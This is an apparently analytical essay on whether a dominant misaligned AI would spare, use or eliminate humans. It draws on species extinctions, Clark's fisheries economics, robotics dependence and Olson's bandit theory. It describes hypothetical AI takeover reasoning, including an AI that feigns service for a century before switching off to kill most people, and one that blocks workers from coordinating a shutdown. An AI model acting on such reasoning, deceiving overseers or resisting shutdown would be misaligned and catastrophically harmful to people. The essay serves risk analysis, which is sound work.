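The fungus that is killing off the northern corroboree frog in southeastern Australia doesn't need that frog to survive, because it infects hundreds of species. Some of them, called reservoir hosts, carry it with little harm. The common eastern froglet is one. Scheele's group found the fungus on 79% of the wild froglets they sampled, and in the laboratory many froglets carried heavy infections for 12 weeks without dying. Corroboree frogs declined where froglets were abundant.

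In the trade-off model, selection acts on virulence because a parasite that kills its host loses the infections that host would have passed on. If nearly all new infections come from froglets, then how quickly the fungus kills corroboree frogs barely affects its spread, so there is almost no selection on its virulence toward them. When some frog populations in Panama began to recover, Jamie Voyles and colleagues tested whether the fungus had become milder. They reported in 2018 that it was as deadly as before and that the frogs' skin secretions had become better at inhibiting it.

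The snake and the fungus both depend on animals, but this did not protect the animals they wiped out. An AI might likewise depend on Earth, on living things or even on people in general without needing any particular species or group of people. Unlike the snake, a planner would consider the food it would lose by wiping out the birds, but it would weigh that loss against the disadvantages of keeping them.

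### The parable of the bees

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, makes the most developed argument from nature for optimism. It partly replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of the sparrows, who plan to raise an owl chick as their servant before they know how to tame an owl. Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Bee Intelligentsia" in 10,000 BC that worries about humans' growing power. The bees are right that humans could wipe them out, but if they understood pollination, they could also predict that humans would one day have good reason to protect them.

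Mutualism of this kind, in which each side gains from the other, is the first of three ways in which Brennan-Marquez thinks relations between agents with different goals usually settle. Another example is the Ethiopian wolf, which hunts rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and leaves their young alone. Vivek Venkataraman's field team found that the wolves succeeded in 67% of attempts among the monkeys and only 25% on their own. An AI might similarly use humans for their senses and hands. If it wanted a rare orchid, it could build many robots to look for it, hire people to find it, or search for it itself and have people pick it. It might also want people to train its robots, or to teach it about emotion or taste. Even if it had no use for humans now, it might keep them in case they became useful later.

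The second outcome is avoidance. Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a diver swims away because this is easier than exterminating jellyfish. Destroying an opponent tends to get harder as the job nears completion, since desperate opponents fight back and improvise. The third is indifference, which Brennan-Marquez considers the most common by far. An AI absorbed in making its own art or mastering Go might ignore people the way people ignore plankton.

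Brennan-Marquez then argues that an AI's greater power would not change the odds. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate humans, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them. People might gladly hire ants to work in tight spaces if they could communicate with them, and an AI could communicate with humans. So without evidence to the contrary, we should expect the usual mix of outcomes, in which catastrophe is rare. Brennan-Marquez concedes that indifference can be deadly. Humans have destroyed many rainforest species without meaning to, and an AI that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would doom civilization.

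The claim about capability leaves out the value of what the weaker party occupies. Call that value $R$, the cost of avoidance $A$ and the cost of elimination $E$. Elimination is the better choice when

$$R > E - A$$

Suppose eliminating the weaker party takes 100 units of resources, avoiding it takes 10, and its land is worth 20. Avoidance is better, because it saves 90 units and gives up only 20. If greater capability cuts both amounts to a tenth, avoidance saves only 9 units, and elimination is better. Reducing both amounts in equal proportion therefore favors elimination whenever the weaker party has something worth taking. Capability could also lower $R$, because, as Brennan-Marquez suggests, an AI with a better way to collect energy would have less use for human power stations. Which effect would be larger depends on how much the AI wants.

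Most of the reasons for avoidance also assume that the weaker side can hit back. Brennan-Marquez writes of "mutually-powerful agents" and uses criminal gangs and competing companies as examples. A dominant AI, however, is by definition beyond punishment, even if resistance might still do it some harm. Even the wolves' restraint is partly enforced by the geladas. Venkataraman once saw a wolf seize a young gelada, and the monkeys made it drop the infant, chased it off and did not let it return.

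### How people treat useful, rival and irrelevant species

Humans are the nearest thing to a dominant agent that other species have met, so their treatment of the animals they depend on is a fair test. On the whole, they keep those animals numerous. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals on Earth, humans 36% and wild mammals 4%. Bees do less well than the parable implies. Beekeepers look after millions of hives of the western honeybee, but it is only one of about 20,000 bee species. The rusty patched bumblebee, also a pollinator, has disappeared from most of its former range in North America. People needed pollination, and one species could supply most of what they paid for.

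Rivals often fared worse. The Tasmanian government believed that thylacines, striped marsupial predators, were killing sheep. It paid 2,184 bounties for them between 1888 and 1909, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. The screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle, is an even better example of people eliminating a rival once they had the means. Ranchers lived with it for generations, picking out maggots and treating wounds, until American scientists learned to sterilize male flies with radiation. Beginning in the 1950s, governments released sterile flies by the billion and cleared the species from the United States and eventually as far south as Panama, though it has since spread north again.

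Keeping a species in case it proves useful can take very little. After smallpox was eradicated, governments kept the virus in freezers at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. An AI that kept humans for the same reason might decide that it needed only a few thousand people, or just their recorded DNA.

The record on bystanders is mixed. The International Union for Conservation of Nature lists roughly 900 species as extinct since 1500, out of more than 160,000 that it has assessed. That is only about 0.6%, which supports Brennan-Marquez. But it also classes more than a quarter of the assessed species as threatened, and farming, logging and building are among the main causes. In most of these cases people wanted the land and did not set out to harm the species.

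### Whether to count relations between species

Brennan-Marquez bases the claim that catastrophe is rare on a count of humans' relations with other species. Humans have harmless relations with an enormous number of ocean species, far more than all the mammals they have ever met. But most of these relations are harmless because humans and these species hardly meet. A worm on the deep seabed is safe from people mainly because they live on land and have had little use for the seabed. Counting the worm as evidence about AI assumes that an AI would have as little use for the places where humans live.

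A better comparison would include only cases in which one side could easily remove the other and wanted what it had. Large land animals come closer to this, since they needed the same land as people and were worth hunting. Of the more than 150 genera of animals heavier than 44 kilograms that existed 50,000 years ago, at least 97 were gone by 10,000 years ago, according to a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. Scientists still disagree about how much of the loss was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate. Even if people caused only half of the losses, the rate would be far above the 0.6% in the modern list.

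Survivorship bias also affects the count. An ecologist who lists today's relations will find the jellyfish, the mosquito and the honeybee, but not the thylacine, which is extinct. A relation that has been peaceful so far may also not stay that way. In 1940, an ecologist would have counted Guam's birds and the brown tree snake as bystanders because they lived on different islands. The snake later reached Guam and wiped out most of its native forest birds.

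Brennan-Marquez describes the relation between humans and mosquitoes as a stable one that kills many mosquitoes without being catastrophic for them "as a class". By that standard, the death of nine in ten people would not be catastrophic for humans if the rest lived on.

The record of how humans treat other species is still not a good base rate by itself. People want food, timber and places to live, which overlap with what other species need, and nobody knows whether an AI's wants would overlap as much with what humans need. The record does suggest that this overlap, and how easily the stronger side can do without the weaker one, are more informative than the number of species that currently coexist with people.

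### What AI hardware needs from people

If the argument turns on dependence, the practical matter is how much an AI needs people and for what. Today the answer is a great deal. The software runs on machines that people build, power and mend:

- Chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Inside a chip factory, robots already carry the silicon wafers from machine to machine, but engineers install, adjust and repair the equipment. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona because it could not find enough people with the skills to install it, and it sent technicians over from Taiwan.
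- Power. Computers can largely run a power station or a grid from a control room. People still inspect boilers and turbines, replace transformers and put lines back up after storms.
- Repair. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts. A restart gets around a broken chip, but somebody still has to replace it.
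- Mining. Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Western Australia since 2008. At the other extreme, many thousands of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo dig cobalt by hand.
- Transport. Driverless trucks began commercial trips in Texas in 2025. Nearly all cargo ships still have crews, and people do much of the loading and unloading at either end.

Machines therefore already do planning, monitoring and fixed-route driving well. The remaining work is mostly manual, in places that weren't designed for robots.

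Robots are improving quickly at physical work. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as its most capable model for turning what a robot sees and hears into movement. Humanoid robots running DeepMind's models sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), though the project is still a proof of concept. That rate is good for sorting brackets but poor for long jobs. If a repair took 50 steps and the robot had one try at each, with the same 96% success rate, it would finish about 13% of repairs. Retrying would improve that result only where a failed attempt breaks nothing.

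Language models that weren't built specifically for robots can now control them too. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm in September and had the model paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader test from November, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice runs, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, working an abacus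 and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together got five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Tests on real robots also show rapid progress and frequent failure. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had unfolded the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts.

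*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, combines results from many such tests. A system counts as reliable at a task if it succeeds at least four times in five. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system was reliable at 17% of tasks in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. If this pace holds, Playground expects that within a year the top performer will complete 90% of the most difficult tasks in one of the main tests on physical robots, at about $12 a task. It adds that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

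As of late 2026, an AI that lost all its human workers would soon stop running, because it would run out of spare parts even if the power stayed on. But the failure of robots at the T-shirt task in the summer is weak evidence that they will still fail at power-line work in ten years.

### Depending on some people and depending on billions

An AI could depend on human workers without needing everyone. The International Energy Agency counted about 67 million energy workers worldwide in 2022, and the International Labour Organization has put the number of miners at around 21 million. Chip factories and data centers employ far fewer. Even if an AI needed 100 million workers, and each of them needed ten other people to grow food, teach, nurse and so on, the total would be 1.1 billion people out of more than eight billion. The real figure would probably be lower, because most of those energy workers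 and miners also serve customers other than AI.

One reply is that nobody could remove the other seven billion people and keep the rest at work. A modern chip depends on thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries, and no one has a complete list of the people needed to make it. The workers also have parents, children and friends among those who would be removed. While an AI is unsure whom it needs, it has a reason to leave almost everyone alone. This protection comes largely from the AI's ignorance and the supply chain's disorder, and an AI that had decades to study the supply chain could reduce both.

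Dependence is also hard to combine with dominance. If technicians can shut an AI down by staying at home, it is not yet fully dominant. It would become dominant either by no longer needing the technicians or by preventing them from acting together. Many people who were useful to stronger parties in the past, including enslaved workers on Caribbean sugar plantations, were in that second position. Their masters needed them as a group but could coerce or replace each of them.

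### How long the dependence might last

People who expect the dependence to last usually point out that human labour is cheap, capable and already available. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) makes the point as a joke. He imagines an AI of middling intelligence that decides to let people believe the machines are serving them. It would have people build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earth minerals because the work is too messy for robots, and carry phones so it could monitor them. People already do all this, so Stock asks why an AI would want to get rid of them. It might also keep them as insurance against an unforeseen crisis on a wet planet that does not suit machines.

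A more serious version of this view is that skilled physical work resists automation because so much of it has never been written down. The technicians TSMC sent to Arizona knew things about installing chipmaking machines that local workers had not learned from any manual. Human bodies also repair themselves, run on food and have dexterous hands. The argument from comparative advantage is that even if robots could do every job, it might remain cheaper for a while to let people do some of them.

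Others expect the dependence to be short. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a sequence in which AI systems first direct human workers, making them far more productive, and factories full of robots then build more robots. They think the number of robots might at first double about once a year. At that pace, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. On their account, humans are most useful to AI just before they stop being useful, so rising demand for human labor would not be a sign that the demand will last.

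The two views disagree more about when robots could do the work than about whether they could. A chip factory takes years to build, and the first robots to run one would need chips from factories that people run. These delays could add up to decades. But just as ranchers did not try to stay dependent on horses, an AI would not be expected to preserve its need for electricians. It has a strong reason to shorten the delays, because any need it cannot meet by itself is a weakness.

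Stock, who does not expect this to happen, also describes how an AI that had tired of humans might get rid of them. It would first spend a hundred years helping people end poverty, running their homes and transport, keeping them company, and working with them to fill the factories with intelligent robots. Then it would switch itself off everywhere. Without power, water or food deliveries, 95% of people would die within months. Few of the survivors would remember how to farm, and hardly anyone would think of attacking the inactive machines. Afterward the AI would turn itself back on and find its equipment nearly intact.

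The details are fanciful, but throughout that century the AI treats people at least as well as an AI that would always need them, and nobody could tell from its conduct which kind it was. Its restraint ends when its dependence does. Waiting a hundred years would be a large sacrifice for the AI unless it cared about the distant future.

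## Time horizon and the economics of using up a living stock

In 1973 Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that killing every animal in a stock can be the most profitable plan even for a sole owner. Such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", Clark wrote in a passage quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007). Economists had previously thought that a fishery's sole owner would not overexploit it. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) recounts that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut reached this conclusion. On this view, a private owner without competitors would never fish a stock below the size that gives the largest lasting catch, however little that owner cared about the future.

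A dominant AI would be a sole owner in this sense, so it would avoid the tragedy of the commons that ruined the cod fishery, but Clark's result would still apply to it.

### The most profitable stock

Clark treated a living stock as an investment. An animal left alive may breed, while the money from a dead one can earn a return somewhere else. In the standard model, a stock of $x$ animals changes at the rate

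$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x) - h, \qquad F(x) = r x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

where $h$ is the yearly harvest and, as in the predator models, $r$ is the growth rate when animals are rare and $K$ the carrying capacity. Suppose that each animal sells for the same price and costs nothing to catch. The discount rate $\rho$ is the yearly rate at which future gains lose value to the owner, including the return the owner could earn elsewhere.

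Sparing one more animal raises the catch that the owner can take every year by $F'(x)$ animals. Killing it and investing the money brings in the equivalent of $\rho$ animals a year. The best stock is the one at which these are equal:

$$F'(x) = r\left(1 - \frac{2x}{K}\right) = \rho \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{r}\right)$$

A species with $K$ = 150,000 and $r$ = 5% a year can supply at most 1,875 animals a year indefinitely, from a stock of 75,000. At that size, an extra animal adds nothing to the yearly catch because crowding cancels out its offspring, so an owner with any positive discount rate gains by killing some. At a discount rate of 3%, the best stock for the owner is 30,000 animals, which yields 1,200 a year. An owner who cuts the stock to that level loses 675 animals a year but gets 45,000 at once. The proceeds from selling them, invested at 3%, bring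 in the equivalent of 1,350 animals a year, which is twice the loss.

At a discount rate of 5% or more, the most profitable choice is to harvest every animal. Even when only a few are left, their numbers grow by no more than 5% a year, so the money from selling them would grow at least as fast if invested.

The table shows what three plans are worth today to an owner who starts with 75,000 animals. Values are in units of the price of one animal, and a yearly income of 1 forever is worth $1/\rho$.

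| Discount rate | Keep 75,000 | Cut to 30,000 | Kill all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 187,500 | 165,000 | 75,000 |
| 3% | 62,500 | 85,000 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 37,500 | 69,000 | 75,000 |

At 3%, exterminating the species is worth more than managing it for the largest lasting catch, although cutting it to 30,000 animals is worth more than either. The price of an animal doesn't affect these rankings, so a more valuable species is no safer. Doubling the price doubles both the gain from killing an animal now and the gain from killing its offspring later.

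### Harvesting costs and rising prices

Rare animals are usually harder to find, and this can save them. If an animal sells for $p$ and costs $c(x)$ to catch when $x$ are left, the rule becomes

$$F'(x) - \frac{c'(x)\,F(x)}{p - c(x)} = \rho$$

The new term is positive because $c(x)$ falls as animals become more common. It is the extra return that a spared animal brings by making the others cheaper to catch.

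Suppose the cost of hunting an animal doubles each time the stock in the example halves, and equals the animal's full price when 15,000 are left. The best stock is then about 50,800 instead of 30,000 at a discount rate of 3%, 37,500 instead of zero at 5%, and about 24,500 at 10%. No discount rate would take it below 15,000, because the hunter would lose money on every animal killed beyond that point.

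This protection depends on hunting becoming unprofitable before the animals run out. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) shows that costs that rise without limit can preserve even a very slow-growing species, but notes that this may not hold for animals that gather in herds or shoals. A crew that finds a shoal of Peruvian anchovy may catch plenty of fish even if it is the last shoal. Under the stricter condition in Clark (1973), if killing the last animal is still profitable, extermination is the best plan whenever $\rho$ is greater than $2r$, which is 10% in the example. When $\rho$ is between 5% and 10%, whether extermination is best depends on how fast costs rise.

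Hunting can also become unprofitable too late to save a species. If a species needs at least 20,000 animals to sustain itself and hunting is profitable until only 15,000 remain, the species will die out even if the hunting then stops. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that if hunting is still profitable below the smallest viable population, a sole owner whose stock is only just above that size does best to hunt it to extinction, even at a low discount rate. Such a stock would take so long to recover that the eventual income is worth very little today.

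Economists disagree about how often the cost of fishing saves a stock from extinction. In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn studied two tuna fisheries, a prawn fishery and an orange roughy fishery. They found that fishing would start to lose money long before the fish were gone, and that with larger stocks the boats could catch as much, or slightly less, with 20 to 30% less effort. Clark, Munro and Sumaila replied in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010) that fears of extinction under private ownership were "not baseless". In a comment on that paper, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered that nobody can assume that extermination is the best plan, even for a slow-growing fish and a much higher discount rate.

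Much of the dispute turns on how the catch $h$ depends on fishing effort $E$ and the size of the stock:

$$h = q E^{a} x^{b}$$

Here $q$ measures how easy the fish are to catch. Munro and Sumaila report Clark's finding that if $a + b$ is greater than 1, extermination is never the best plan. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extermination best. To wipe out a stock, a fleet must keep taking a larger share each year than the stock can replace. When $a + b$ is greater than 1, the cost of taking a given share shrinks more slowly than the value of that share as the stock declines, and eventually exceeds it. In the model that Grafton's team estimated for one of its four fisheries, the sum was 1, so extermination could be the best plan.

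Rising prices can cancel the protection that costs provide. In the example, catching an animal costs half its price when 30,000 are left. If buyers pay twice as much every time the population halves, the price keeps pace with the cost, and the hunter's profit stays at half the price however few animals remain. The last animals are then the most profitable to kill. This is most likely with trophies and other goods that people want because they are rare. Where people can switch to something else, the price cannot rise much.

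A price that rises regardless of how many animals the owner kills has the opposite effect, because it rewards waiting. If the price in the original example, without hunting costs, rose by 2% a year, an owner with a discount rate of 5% would need only 3% from breeding. The best stock would be 30,000 animals instead of zero.

### What whaling shows about discounting and open access

Whales breed slowly and whalers hunted them for profit, so whaling is a natural test of Clark's theory. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999.

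Modern whaling began in Norway in the 1860s, when Svend Foyn developed a cannon-fired harpoon with an explosive head. According to *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, by the fisheries scientist Sidney Holt, Foyn worked the country's northern coast alone for a decade. By 1896, 19 companies were whaling there. They exterminated the local whales and moved on to Spitsbergen, Iceland and eventually the Antarctic. In the 1927/28 Antarctic season, 17 factory ships and 61 smaller catcher boats took about 14,000 whales. Three years later, 41 factory ships and 200 catchers took more than 40,000. An international scientific council had warned governments in 1929 that the expansion was a real menace to the stocks.

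Whalers reduced Antarctic blue whales from about 239,000 to about 360 by the early 1970s. *A Whale of a Recovery for California's Blue Whales* (2014) reports that 346,000 were harpooned in Antarctic waters between 1905 and 1971, more than were ever alive at one time, because the whales kept breeding. Ship surveys suggest that the survivors then increased by about 8.2% a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 14.8%. *Capture–recapture estimates of Antarctic blue whale abundance and population growth rate* (2024) estimates from photographs of individual whales that the population grew by 10 or 11% a year and numbered about 1,800 in 2018/19.

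If blue whale populations grow by 8.2% a year when the whales are rare, the simple model implies that the original population could have supplied about 4,900 whales a year forever. Whalers killed an average of about 5,200 a year from 1905 to 1971. They destroyed the stock for an average catch only slightly above the sustainable one, although much of that catch came early.

Discounting doesn't easily explain this. With the same growth rate, no hunting costs and a discount rate of 5%, a sole owner would have kept about 47,000 blue whales. Cutting them to 360 would have made sense only if the owner could earn about 8% or more elsewhere and the last few hundred whales were still profitable to hunt. But if the true growth rate is near the bottom of the range, at 1.6%, even the return on a government bond might have been high enough to justify it.

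Open access, in which anyone may hunt, is a simpler explanation. It put whaling companies in the same position as the cod fishers. Companies in this position act as if their discount rate were infinite and hunt until it is no longer profitable. In the example with costs, they stop when the stock falls to 15,000 animals, as would a sole owner with no interest in the future. We therefore cannot tell from the size of a ruined stock whether competition or extreme impatience ruined it.

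*Navigating the Commons* (Yun 2025) measures the effect of competition on American whalers, who hunted without regulation in the nineteenth century. A 1% fall in the whale stock cut a firm's catch by about 5.2%. Between 1820 and 1850 the stock fell by 14%, enough to cut the catch of a firm with the same ships and crew by about 54%. The competing firms lacked the strong reason a sole owner would have had to avoid that loss, and the total capacity of their fleet grew by 545% over the same period.

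Two other studies of what a manager interested only in profit would have done reach different answers. Conrad and Bjørndal (1993), in *On the Resumption of Commercial Whaling*, calculated the most profitable stock of minke whales in the northeast Atlantic. With a fleet of average productivity, it ranged from 57,770 to 81,052 adults, out of about 82,000 before whaling. Hunting costs were high enough that it paid to keep at least 70% of the whales. Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, studied the eastern Arctic bowhead, which the early Dutch whaling industry helped to wipe out. Under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, rules that maximized profit would have saved the bowhead and made the whalers richer. Allen and Keay consider those assumptions implausible in this case. Under more realistic ones, no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the whales. Ending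 competition among the whalers would therefore probably not have been enough to save the bowhead.

The cost of finding scarce blue whales protected them less than it might have, because whalers had other species to hunt. *Plight of the Whales* explains that the Antarctic quota did not distinguish between species and that whalers preferred blue whales. A fleet already hunting fin whales could kill any blue whale it met at little extra cost. The brown tree snake wiped out Guam's birds in the same way, because it had other prey to live on as the birds became scarce. Scarcity also raised prices. According to *The Doomed Whales*, a 1966 newspaper article, whale oil in London rose from £36 10s a ton in 1962 to £90 a ton in what was then the latest season. At that price, a whale could cost more than twice as much to catch as in 1962 and still be worth hunting.

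Costs may nevertheless explain why any great whales are left. Schneider and Pearce (2005) argue that economics did more to save them than the worldwide ban on commercial whaling that took effect in 1986.

*Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor 2009) compares countries by how well they can enforce limits on a resource, how much excess capacity they have to exploit it, and how much they would gain by extinguishing it. A dominant AI could enforce any limit it chose and would have no rivals competing for the resource. Weak enforcement and rivalry, the explanation that best fits blue whales, would therefore not apply to it. It could still gain from extinguishing the resource, which is the explanation that fits the bowhead.

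### Impatience and the return available elsewhere

Patience alone does not guarantee that an AI will be restrained, because impatience is only one of the things that raise a discount rate. An AI has no natural lifespan, so it might care as much about the year 3000 as about next year, but it may still have a high discount rate if other investments pay well.

Patience leads to restraint if no other asset grows. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) considers an owner who seeks the highest average catch over an unlimited future, without discounting, from a population that fluctuates at random. The best plan never drives the population extinct. The paper also cites earlier work showing that when the owner discounts future catches from a fluctuating population, immediate extermination is often best, even at discount rates that would be safe for the population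 in a steady environment.

But the proceeds of a harvest can usually grow too. In *The price of whales*, Cherfas describes learning from Sidney Holt that setting the right quota was not the main problem, because money multiplies faster than whales. A perfectly patient agent might have to choose between leaving an animal to breed at 5% a year and killing it, selling it and reinvesting the money at 10%. After 50 years, the first choice leaves the agent with about 11 animals, and the second with enough money to buy about 117 at the original price. After 100 years, the figures are about 132 and 13,800. The longer the agent is willing to wait, the more it gains by killing the animal now. Its patience affects how much it spends along the way, but gives it no reason to hold the slower-growing asset.

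People differ from whales because most of what an AI could get from them would come from their work, and it would not have to kill them to get it. The formula for income from the living covers this case once it includes discounting. The stronger party gains by killing when

$$B > \frac{b}{m + \rho}$$

where $b$, $B$ and $m$ are, as before, the yearly income, the single gain from killing and the rate at which the arrangement would otherwise end. If an AI never died and could replace each worker with the next generation, $m$ might be close to zero. It would then spare people if the single gain was worth less than $b/\rho$.

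At a discount rate of 5%, $b/\rho$ is 20 years of income. If the AI could double its wealth every year, the pace that Davidson and Hadshar think robots might reach at first, $\rho$ would be about 69% and $b/\rho$ would be less than a year and a half of income. The AI would then gain by killing people even if they were very productive and it was not at all impatient. If it had an even better use for their land, patience could become a reason to replace them.

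Models of a patient AI usually express patience as a discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one unit received next period. With yearly periods, a discount rate $\rho$ of 5% gives $\delta = 1/(1+\rho) \approx 0.95$. In Thompson's model of an AI without rivals, for example, the AI holds back only if $\delta$ is high enough. But if money can double every year, a unit next year is worth only half a unit now, so $\delta$ is 0.5 even for an agent that will live forever.

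### Limits on fast growth

Nothing can double every year for long. Once an AI had built on the best sites and used the most accessible energy, each further investment would bring in less, and slow-growing assets would become more attractive. Its territory in space could grow by about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. If its return on investment fell to those rates, the best stock in Clark's example without hunting costs would be 30,000 after a century and 70,500 after a thousand years.

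*Over-exploitation of natural resources is followed by inevitable declines in economic growth* models a society that behaves this way. At first it expands its harvest into untouched ecosystems. Once it is using the whole ecosystem, it cannot harvest more without reducing what nature can supply later. The discount rate then falls if the technology for using natural resources improves more slowly than the rest of the economy. Unsustainable harvesting shrinks, but only after the society has no untouched ecosystems left.

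This order of events is bad for anything that cannot be restored. An AI would earn its highest returns early, while it was still building robots and power stations, so it would be most tempted to use up a living stock then. Suppose it could double its wealth every year for 20 years before growth slowed. Materials taken at the start would grow about a millionfold, while a herd left to breed at 5% a year would not quite triple. The AI would still have reason to spare the herd if it expected living things to become enormously more valuable later, or if it needed something it could not rebuild.

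The relevant return is also what the AI could earn on the extra resources from harvesting, which may be much less than its whole economy's growth rate. If a shortage of chip factories limited its growth, more timber or farmland would add little, even if the rest of the economy was expanding fast. The owner in Clark's model can always sell another animal at the same price, but a dominant AI might have nobody to sell to and would have to use the harvest itself. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, show that if each additional animal harvested at one time is worth less than the one before, a discount rate above the species' growth rate makes extermination the best plan only when the stock starts small. An owner with a large stock may do better to harvest it slowly and never exterminate it. This protection is strongest for things the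 AI could use only in small amounts, and weakest for energy and metal, which it could put into more machines.

An AI that expected growth to slow could also keep a small breeding stock and use up the rest. In Clark's example, 100 animals left alone would take about 119 years to become 30,000 again, if no disease or bad season killed them first. Few human owners would wait that long. The wait would matter much less to an AI with no natural lifespan, so patience could make it more willing to accept a temporary collapse.

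## When one ruler controls everything

People work less when they expect to lose what they make, so a ruler who takes too much loses income. This loss is largest when several rulers or gangs take from the same people. Clark's sole owner of a fishery does not lose income this way, because fish breed just as fast whether or not a fleet is about to catch them.

Suppose a village would produce 100 units a year if nobody took anything, and produces one unit less for each percentage point of its output that bandits take. A single bandit does best by taking 50%. The village then produces 50 units, and he gets 25. If $n$ bandits rob the village independently, each ignores how much his own thefts reduce what the others can steal, and does best by taking $1/(n+1)$ of the output.

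| Bandits | Total share taken | Village output | Bandits' total income | Left to villagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 67% | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

This is a tragedy of the commons in which the villagers are the shared resource. A bandit who drives out the other eight and cuts the total share taken from the villagers to 50% raises his own income from 1 unit to 25, and the villagers' income rises by the same amount.

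### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of government on this change. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) distinguishes roving bandits, who plunder a place and move on, from stationary bandits, who settle down, keep other thieves out and take a regular share. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

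Olson says that such a ruler has an encompassing interest in the territory, meaning a stake in its output that grows with the share he can claim. This gives him a reason to protect his subjects and even to spend money on them. If he collects a third of any increase in income, he gains from paying for a road if it raises income by more than three times its cost. His subjects would gain from any road that raised income by more than its cost, so he would not build many of the roads that would benefit them.

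Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But the same self-interest leads the bandit to raise taxes until raising them further would bring in less money.

A ruler's incentive to leave property alone depends on how long he expects to rule. According to Olson, a ruler gains by seizing any asset that will yield less in taxes during his time in power than it is worth now. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last five years gains by seizing it, while one who expects to last 20 gains more by leaving it alone (ignoring discounting). A ruler who expects to lose power immediately has the same incentive as a roving bandit to take everything he can. Olson adds that nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, so even a patient one has trouble persuading people that their property is safe.

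Olson supports this with historical examples, but it is easy to choose examples that fit a theory. Researchers in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have tested his theory more systematically.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Since the 1990s, militias, foreign armed groups and members of the national army have controlled villages and mines in eastern Congo. One group had 2,377 members in 2017 and controlled 108 villages. It took a census, collected a monthly poll tax, punished theft and taxed businesses at a rate competitive with the government's.

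*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) examines what makes such groups settle. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing the history of the village and its mines year by year from 1995. They trained local elders and other experts to compile it, then checked it against private interviews with households.

The study compares coltan and gold. Miners carry coltan, an ore used in electronics, out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so an armed group at the exit can see and tax it. A miner typically extracts between 0.1 and 10 grams of gold a day and can hide or swallow it. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Congo had little influence on either price, so the armed groups probably did not cause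 the increases.

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups set up checkpoints at the mines, taxed the output and provided protection. When gold became more valuable, they settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they sold work permits and taxed the food markets. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, protection and control at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the gold price raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33. But the share of coltan areas that came under attack also rose by 65 percentage points in 2000.

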